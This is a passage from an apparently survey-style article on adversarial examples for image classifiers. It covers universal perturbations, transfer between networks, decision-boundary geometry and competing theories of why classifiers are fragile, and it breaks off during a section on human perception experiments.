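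The table shows how often the result changed the label of a new ImageNet photograph. No pixel value changed by more than 10 levels out of 255, which is 2.5 times the usual limit for ImageNet.

| Network used to build the perturbation | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
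| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

These perturbations came from 10,000 images, but 500 images were enough to produce one that changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Most of the new labels belonged to a few classes, which may occupy large regions of the input space.

Universal perturbations are much longer than minimal ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed theirs an ℓ2 length of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, about 4% of the length of an average image. They estimated that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of most images. By the square-root rule, the shortest perturbation for a single image is then about 50, so the universal one is roughly 40 times as long. On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random perturbations of the same length changed 10%.

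The shortest perturbations for different images also have a lot in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the 100 directions that best captured them. A random combination of these directions changed 38% of predicted labels, many more than random noise did but well short of the 85% changed by their universal perturbation.

Curvature accounts for much of the remaining gap. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary curves strongly towards most images in the same few directions. To test this, they averaged the boundary's curvature at the points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the directions with the largest positive values. Random combinations of these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needed.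 A second network shared some of these directions.

There are many such combinations, which may be why training against universal perturbations helped little. When the 2016 team trained VGG-F on ten of these perturbations, the success rate of a newly built one fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the process brought no further improvement.

### Boundaries that models share

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. This could happen because the two models' boundaries lie close together. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues checked this by comparing where different digit classifiers changed their predictions along the same line.

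For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. This was true even in random directions and in the direction of an image from another class. For two neural networks, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool the second one too.

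The gap rose only to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that such training mostly hides useful gradients and barely moves the boundary. But Carlini and Katz's team calculated exact distances for small digit-classifying networks and found that they grew, on average, with adversarial training. The two teams may have used different forms of adversarial training.

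Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to an error within a fixed perturbation length ε. For a flat boundary at distance r, the maximum is (ε/r)², rounded down, because each direction needs a cosine of at least r/ε with the shortest perturbation, and the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The maximum is 4 when ε is twice r and 100 when ε is ten times r. The count therefore depends on the choice of ε as well as on the network.

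The table shows the results for digits with an ℓ2 budget of 5. The last column shows how often random combinations of the directions caused an error.

| Type of network | Directions found | Directions that transferred | Errors on the first / second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% / 63% |

The counts are not reliable as numbers of dimensions, because the method clips pixel values after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point this out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. When they checked 100 images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. Even so, the last column is good evidence that errors fill much of the space between the directions.

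How well a perturbation transfers between models depends on how similar the models are. In tests on the digits 8 and 9, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that models with more closely aligned gradients also had more similar adversarial perturbations. Transfer isn't inevitable, since Tramèr and colleagues altered a set of digit images so that adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

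### The surroundings of adversarial examples

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundary from both ordinary images and adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, they moved from each image in 1,000 random directions until the predicted label changed. From adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, most directions soon led back to the original label.

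Such examples are therefore fragile. A majority vote over 100 slightly altered copies restored the correct label for 71% of them on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. He and colleagues then designed an attack that also made the network mislabel 19 points around the adversarial example. The root-mean-square change per pixel value rose from 0.82 to 1.13 levels, and the vote was right only 5% of the time. A classifier that used the distances and labels around an image could still tell these examples from ordinary images with 90.4% accuracy.

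Adversarial examples can lie farther from the boundary than ordinary images do. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary was 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for ordinary images.

Adversarial examples also seem to belong to the same regions as ordinary images with the same predicted label. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) looked for paths that connected pairs of images without changing the predicted label. They started with a straight line and, if its midpoint had a different label, moved that point back into the region. They then repeated this for each half.

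They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds on CaffeNet: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and perturbed noise. They found a path between the images every time, on average only 0.01% longer than a straight line. For instance, an image that the network mislabels as a puma appears to lie in the same region as real pumas. They checked only closely spaced points along each path, so they could have missed a very narrow gap.

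### Fifty directions around each image

One early view, which Paiton and colleagues attribute to Szegedy and colleagues, was that adversarial examples are isolated. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a version of it in which small, improbable pockets of error densely fill the space of images. Paiton and colleagues tested this by mapping the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. For each image, they took three steps:

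1. Find the shortest perturbation that causes any wrong label and keeps every pixel value within its limits.
2. Find the shortest one that is also perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and repeat until there are 50.
3. Choose 100 random combinations of these directions and use binary search to find the boundary along each.

The table shows how many of the 100 images had the boundary within a given distance in the first and tenth directions. These counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

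| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training: 1st | 10th | Adversarial training: 1st | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For every image on the ordinary network, the boundary lay within the usual budget of 0.5 in at least ten perpendicular directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away. The distance grew most over the first few directions, then slowly up to the 50th.

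The distance to the boundary rose smoothly as the researchers added directions to the random combinations, which is the main evidence against isolated pockets. If errors occurred only in separate pockets, a direction between two adversarial ones would often miss both, and the distance would jump. Close boundary points therefore form large, continuous areas, as the paths and random combinations in the earlier studies also suggest. In a few cases, the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them, but this was less common after adversarial training.

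These areas still cover only a small part of the input space, since 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. The 50 directions also can't all lead to flat borders. If the correct class had a flat border with each of the nine other classes, an exact search would find no more than nine perpendicular directions that reach another class. Either the later directions lead to curved parts of the boundary, or the search did not find the exact shortest perturbation at each step.

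The distances along the 50 directions are upper bounds, because the search is approximate and each choice limits the later ones. A different set of 50 might reach the boundary at shorter distances, which would strengthen the case against isolated pockets. The distances for random combinations, however, may be too short, because Paiton and colleagues discarded boundary points outside the pixel limits, and those points were probably further away on average. This removed up to 60% of the combinations for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

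A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results. With ordinary training, its distances were close to those of ResNet-50, so the training method mattered more than the design. The CIFAR-10 results cover only these two convolutional designs, with one trained copy of each version. For digits, the team trained five copies, and the results varied little between them. However, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digit images.

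### Negative on average, positive in a few directions

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature at boundary points near 50 of the images, in the first ten directions for each. ReLUs produce a boundary made of flat pieces, which have no curvature, so they trained versions of ResNet-50 with smooth units instead. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures. On the ordinary network, their mean tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the image on average. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images.

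Fawzi and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2018 on two older CIFAR-10 networks. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and the rest tended to be negative. This may seem to conflict with the strongly positive curvature behind universal perturbations, which largely the same researchers had reported for one of these networks.

One result is an average over all 3,071 principal curvatures, while the other, from the work on universal perturbations, covers directions chosen for having the most positive curvature. Suppose 50 curvatures are +1 and the other 3,021 are −0.02. The average is about −0.003, even though the boundary bends sharply towards the image in 50 directions. Random noise mostly moves the image along the many slightly negative directions, while a universal perturbation moves it along the few positive ones.

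The studies also chose directions differently. Paiton and colleagues searched for the closest boundary to each image separately, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for directions that many images share. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) cautions that, strictly speaking, principal directions are defined at a single boundary point, so calling a shared direction "principal" uses the term loosely.

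Negative mean curvature can also reveal very small perturbations. An image that has only just crossed the boundary is on the other side of the same surface, so the curvature has the opposite sign. Fawzi and colleagues used this to tell original images from perturbed ones on GoogLeNet with more than 95% accuracy, but accuracy fell when they made the perturbations longer. (A table in the earlier version of their study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), wrongly swaps the two signs given in its text.) The same geometry may explain why He and colleagues found the original label in most directions around Carlini and Wagner's examples.

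Paiton and colleagues question the formulas behind the earlier curvature measurements, which they tested on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) had an average error of 0.1. One extra zero among ten curvature values would produce this error, but it would hardly matter among thousands of values. The formula that Fawzi and colleagues printed had an average error of about 150 because it leaves out a step that scales the gradient to length 1. If Fawzi and colleagues included that step in their calculations, their results would stand, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier values may be correct.

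### Which labels lie nearby

Adversarial training usually increased the variety of wrong labels near an image. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is zero when all the nearby wrong labels match and rises as they become more numerous and evenly spread. On ResNet-50, entropy rose for eight of the ten classes. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, while for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the labels closest to an image reflect similarity of meaning less after adversarial training.

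The effect was weaker on WideResNet-70-16, where entropy rose for only six classes. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 on ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 on WideResNet-70-16. With only ten images per class, these differences may partly be due to chance.

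## Theories of why the boundary lies so close

Geometric measurements show how near the boundary is and in how many directions, but not why training leaves it there. Researchers have looked for the cause in the models, the data, the training method and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### Many small changes in a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear classifiers. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change a linear classifier's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, this maximum is ε · m · n, so it grows with the size of the image even when ε stays fixed. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score can change by up to 0.25 for a digit image of 784 pixels and by up to 47 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

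Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells the digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The success of the single-step fast gradient sign method supports this view, and so does the fact that random perturbations must be much longer to cross the boundary.

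However, high dimension does not make every linear classifier fragile, because the score is also a sum over all the pixels and can grow as fast as the change a perturbation causes in it. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) gives the example of images that are all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with noise of up to 0.1 on each value. A linear classifier that sums the values withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.9, however many pixels there are. The linear argument therefore also assumes that the contributions of different pixels largely cancel out on ordinary images. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) expresses this as the condition that |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, in which case small ℓ2 perturbations exist.

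Nearly linear parts do not fully explain the fragility of deep networks either, because adversarial training moves the boundary several times further away in networks built from the same parts. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that deep networks, unlike linear ones, can separate the classes while staying constant around each training image, but that ordinary training does not require this constancy.

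### Rare errors that lie near everything

Another explanation is that classifiers make some errors, and in a high-dimensional space even a tiny set of misclassified inputs can be close to almost every input.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this question with an artificial task. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere it is on. In 500 dimensions, they trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

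The explanation is that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one chooses to put the poles. The arrangement of errors that keeps them furthest from other points is a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to most points. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

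Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, as in randomised smoothing. For n = 500, this gives 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their errors were nearly as far away as the bound allows.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, and separately Shafahi and colleagues, extended this argument beyond spheres to distributions in which any set containing a fixed share of the inputs is close to nearly all other inputs. A classifier with a substantial error rate on such a distribution must have an error near almost every input. Shafahi and colleagues' bounds weaken as images cluster more tightly in small parts of the input space.

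Real images may cluster too tightly for these bounds to matter. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such proofs need a precise description of the distribution, so they usually cover simple artificial ones. Gilmer and colleagues found a counterexample for handwritten digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, although geometry alone would allow them to be about five times as far away.

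Adversarial training also counts against a tight link between accuracy and distance, since it moves the boundary away while usually making ordinary accuracy worse.

### Errors in noise

Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to images, as in randomised smoothing. The distribution of noisy copies around any one image is known exactly, so they did not need to describe the distribution of real images.

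By the same reasoning as in smoothing, if the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the image, the share of noisy copies that cross it is μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to boundaries of any shape. If the classifier mislabels a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the median distance for a flat boundary.

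With σ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Error rate in noise | Median distance to an error, at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

The noise moves the image by about σ√n, which grows with the number of pixels even though the pixel count does not appear in the formula. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this distance is about 39. If the classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, half of the copies have an error within 0.23. For the median distance to an error to reach 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the error rate in this noise would have to fall to about three in ten million.

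Ford and colleagues compared the bound with the median distances to the boundary in five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The median distances were close to the maximum the bound allows. The gradient search used to find these distances can overestimate them, so the true distances may be further below the maximum. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

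The theorem covers noisy copies of an image. For the original image, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat, but its predictions were close for most test images. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. By the formula, the nearest such error should be at a distance of 0.246, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network was a clearer exception, because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

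A network's error rate on noisy inputs thus roughly predicts how close the boundary is, without assuming that the boundary has unusual bends or pockets. It does not explain why the network makes those errors.

### Stable in noise but easy to attack

However, a classifier that almost never fails in noise can still have a boundary very close by. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. For each image, they found a small adversarial perturbation, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to a set number of times as long. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians for networks that each distinguish two classes. The last three columns show the share of attackable test images misclassified under at least one random perturbation.

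| Network | Attackable | Random, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a fixed distance to a flat boundary, random noise becomes exponentially less likely to cross it as the number of dimensions rises. Ford and colleagues' formula implies the same. If one noisy copy in 2,000 crosses a flat boundary, the boundary is 3.3σ away, while the noise is about 55σ long for CIFAR-10 and 388σ for ImageNet. So the noise must be about 17 times as long as the shortest perturbation on CIFAR-10, and 118 times as long on ImageNet, to cause one error in 2,000 tries.

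By that calculation, the 40.6% for CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high. With a flat boundary and noise ten times as long as the shortest perturbation, only about one image in 30,000 should show an error. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack did not find the shortest perturbations. Overestimating their length by 60% would be enough to explain the result.

These results suggest that training on noisy images is an inefficient defence, because random noise rarely points towards the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding random noise to each pixel during training reduced the error rate on adversarial digits only from 89.4% to 86.2%. Sutton and colleagues found that training with noise reduced accuracy considerably without making the networks much harder to attack. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate improvement in robustness, so the benefit may depend on the amount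 of noise and the network.

### Predictive but fragile features

The theories so far treat adversarial examples as mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

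E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A feature is robustly useful if it stays positively correlated with the correct label, on average, even after an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using fragile features.

A small example shows how much accuracy they can add. Suppose each input has two independent, normally distributed values. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of problem. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40 here.

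| Values the classifier uses | Accuracy | Distance from the class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| Second only | 97.7% | 0.10 |
| Both | 98.7% | 0.12 |

In some classification problems, the most accurate classifier is very fragile even though it has learned the data perfectly. For such problems, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on input values that are useful but that small perturbations can easily change. This would explain why adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

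To test whether real images contain such features, they built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. Take each training image and choose a wrong label for it.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network predict that label.
3. Store the perturbed image with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

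The wrong label was random in one version and depended on the image's original class in the other, so every cat might be labeled "dog". The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong label fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

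The network in the last row scored 43.7% on ordinary test images. If it had learned from the visible content of its training images, it would have labeled nearly every test image incorrectly. It must have learned from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also generated images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so robustness depends on the data as well as the network's design and training method. Fragile features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because separate networks trained on similar data would learn the same features. Network designs that learned more from the perturbed images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

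### Replies to the feature theory

In a 2019 reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that when the wrong labels are random, a perturbation can slightly strengthen robust features of the new class, and a network could learn from those. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed but noted that this does not affect the version where the original class determines the wrong label, since there the robust features would lead the network to the wrong answer.

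Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. His search pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similarly trained networks on the correct one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, giving each class the label of the next one in the list. The last two columns show how often the new network gave ordinary images the correct label and how often the shifted one.

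| Search | Fools its target | Also fools a new network | Correct label learned | Shifted label learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network nearly every time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct labels, so fragile features cannot explain all adversarial examples. Even with the ordinary ℓ∞ search, the new network relied on the visible content more often than on the perturbation.

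Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out other causes. They also thought the table supported their theory, because the perturbations that did not transfer were the ones from which models learned nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that a feature's usefulness should be tested across several learning methods.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

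A classifier can also be fragile because it is sensitive to directions that carry no information. Suppose each input has two values: a, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and b, which is always 0. The boundaries a = 0 and a + 10b = 0 classify these inputs equally well. But each input is at distance 1 from the first boundary and only about 0.1 from the second, and the shortest perturbation to the second boundary is almost entirely a change in b.

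*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* proposes that the boundary can tilt towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary, with little effect on accuracy. Similarly, the textbook's analysis of linear classifiers shows that if the learned weights point in a very different direction from the true ones, adversarial examples exist even when the classifier's margin is larger than the true margin.

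Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's dimpled-manifold theory applies the same idea to curved boundaries. It assumes that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training first brings the boundary close to this surface, then pushes it slightly to one side or the other around each group of images, forming shallow dimples. The shortest path across the boundary therefore leaves the surface, in a direction in which natural images do not vary.

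Both theories predict perturbations that look meaningless and explain how high accuracy can coexist with a nearby boundary. But an input doesn't have to leave the data to be misclassified, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the sphere itself in the two-spheres task. The relabelling experiment is also hard to explain if perturbations contain only directions unrelated to ordinary images.

### Why training can settle on a fragile solution

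In the example with a and b, gradient training does not remove the tilt directly. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the corresponding input value, and b is always 0, so the weight on b keeps its random starting value. Training increases the weight on a, which gradually straightens the boundary, but nothing in the loss ensures that it straightens enough.

Training can make a robust classifier fragile. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, on the two-spheres task, starting from weights that made no errors. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. When they trained the same design from scratch on a million points, at least 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. The network was still almost perfectly accurate because the errors on different axes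 cancelled out for typical points. With unlimited training data, the network found a perfect solution.

Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images shows that fitting incorrect labels can bring the boundary close to the data. He gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all of them. An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer for almost every test image, although a simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9. Stopping training after one pass through the data left the network robust.

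Robustness did not require giving up accuracy in either of these cases. Ilyas and colleagues describe another such case, a pair of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but training with any standard loss produces a fragile one.

However, the training objective does not always favour fragile solutions. Walker and colleagues proved that if the data are sufficiently sparse and the network's local slopes and offsets are limited in size, the classifier with the lowest loss responds only to changes in the direction of each training image. It is also the most robust of the comparable classifiers that are linear near the image. The result applies to the lowest-loss solution, not necessarily to the one that gradient training reaches.

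### The cost of an irregular boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, asked how much extra error small perturbations must cause when the true classes have an irregular border. Their theory covers two classes. It describes the border with two numbers:

- β measures how smoothly the probability of each class changes in the direction where it is least smooth.
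- α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are. The share of inputs for which this probability is within t of one half is at most proportional to t^α.

For ℓ2 perturbations of up to r, the unavoidable extra error in the worst case grows in proportion to

r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1, and r if αβ > 1

With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75. Making perturbations smaller by a factor of 100 then reduces the extra error by a factor of only about 32. Smoothness in other directions helps a classifier learn from fewer examples but does not change this exponent.

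The proof concerns narrow regions where the more likely label briefly switches. If a classifier keeps the surrounding label across a region of width h, it loses ordinary accuracy roughly in proportion to h^(β+1). If it switches labels there, inputs within r of the new boundary become vulnerable, which lowers accuracy under attack by roughly r. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, keeping the surrounding label is better for regions narrower than about 0.1. A classifier tuned only for ordinary accuracy would switch labels in many of these regions and so have more boundary close to its inputs.

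Zhang and colleagues assume that the density of inputs stays above some positive minimum throughout the space of possible values. Natural images do not meet this condition. The theory also gives worst-case growth rates, not the distance to the boundary for a particular network.

### Features that share neurons

Another theory is that the boundary lies close because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can exploit the overlaps.

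Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with the directions for 99 unrelated features. Raising each of these features by 0.1 raises the network's reading for "cat" by 0.99, almost as much as raising the "cat" feature itself by 1. Many small changes add up, as in the linear theory, but here the overlaps determine which ones do.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced this explanation and reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features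 settled into opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into separate features, on ImageNet ResNet-18s with different levels of adversarial training. The autoencoders reproduced the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and it also fits the theory of fragile features, because if adversarial training makes a network drop those features, the network has fewer left to store.

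Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the perturbations themselves. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. A linear network squeezes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k is

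δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W maps the input to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. Perturbations from projected gradient descent matched this prediction closely, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, the classes no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Superposition may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in the training data occurred independently, networks arranged their features differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred together in a strong pattern, networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

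In image classifiers, the evidence depends on the width of the layer before the output. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer there and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted a perturbation's effect on the logits. They excluded the logits of the original and target classes, which change by design.

| Data | Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation | Ordinary accuracy |
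|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| | 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| | 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| | 100 | 0.34 | 70.2% |

With one dimension per class, the overlaps predict little on CIFAR-10, although attacks still succeed. Superposition in the final layer is therefore not the main cause there, but features in earlier layers may also overlap. Networks without a narrow layer can develop the same problem. In a CIFAR-10 network, stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

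### Which theories are compatible

Many of these theories can be true at once because they explain different things. Ford and colleagues' bound holds whatever causes the errors on noisy inputs, so it is compatible with all the others. The linear theory explains how small changes add up to a large one. Fragile features, leftover weights and superposition are possible reasons why a network responds to those changes, and all three could contribute to the effect of a single perturbation.

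The stronger versions of these theories conflict. If high-dimensional geometry made nearby errors unavoidable at current accuracy, adversarial training could not move the boundary without also reducing ordinary errors. The relabelling experiment should have failed if every perturbation led away from the data, and Nakkiran's search should have failed if every perturbation relied on fragile features of the data.

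Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on the pattern in the data and the perturbations allowed, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the pattern, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the overlap between features throughout a real network while keeping its training data and accuracy the same. Experiments with narrow layers come closest so far, but they control the overlap only in the final layer, and in the vision transformers the narrowest layers also reduced accuracy.

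## What people see in perturbed images

Most studies assume, without checking, that a small perturbation leaves an image's correct label unchanged. Experiments with people can test this, but the results depend on how long people look, which answers they can choose from and which network the perturbation targets.

People's answers depend on the question they are asked. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and had to say which one was perturbed, or that the two were the same. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, they were wrong 65% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This suggests that people cannot see perturbations of that size in such photographs. People can often see larger perturbations but may still recognise the object easily.

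### Brief glimpses

Given enough time, almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so a slight effect on perception would rarely cause an error. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder by showing each photograph for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random high-contrast patterns. Their 38 participants then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

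Nobody can compute gradients for a human brain, so the researchers relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. The ℓ∞ limit let each pixel value change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to see.

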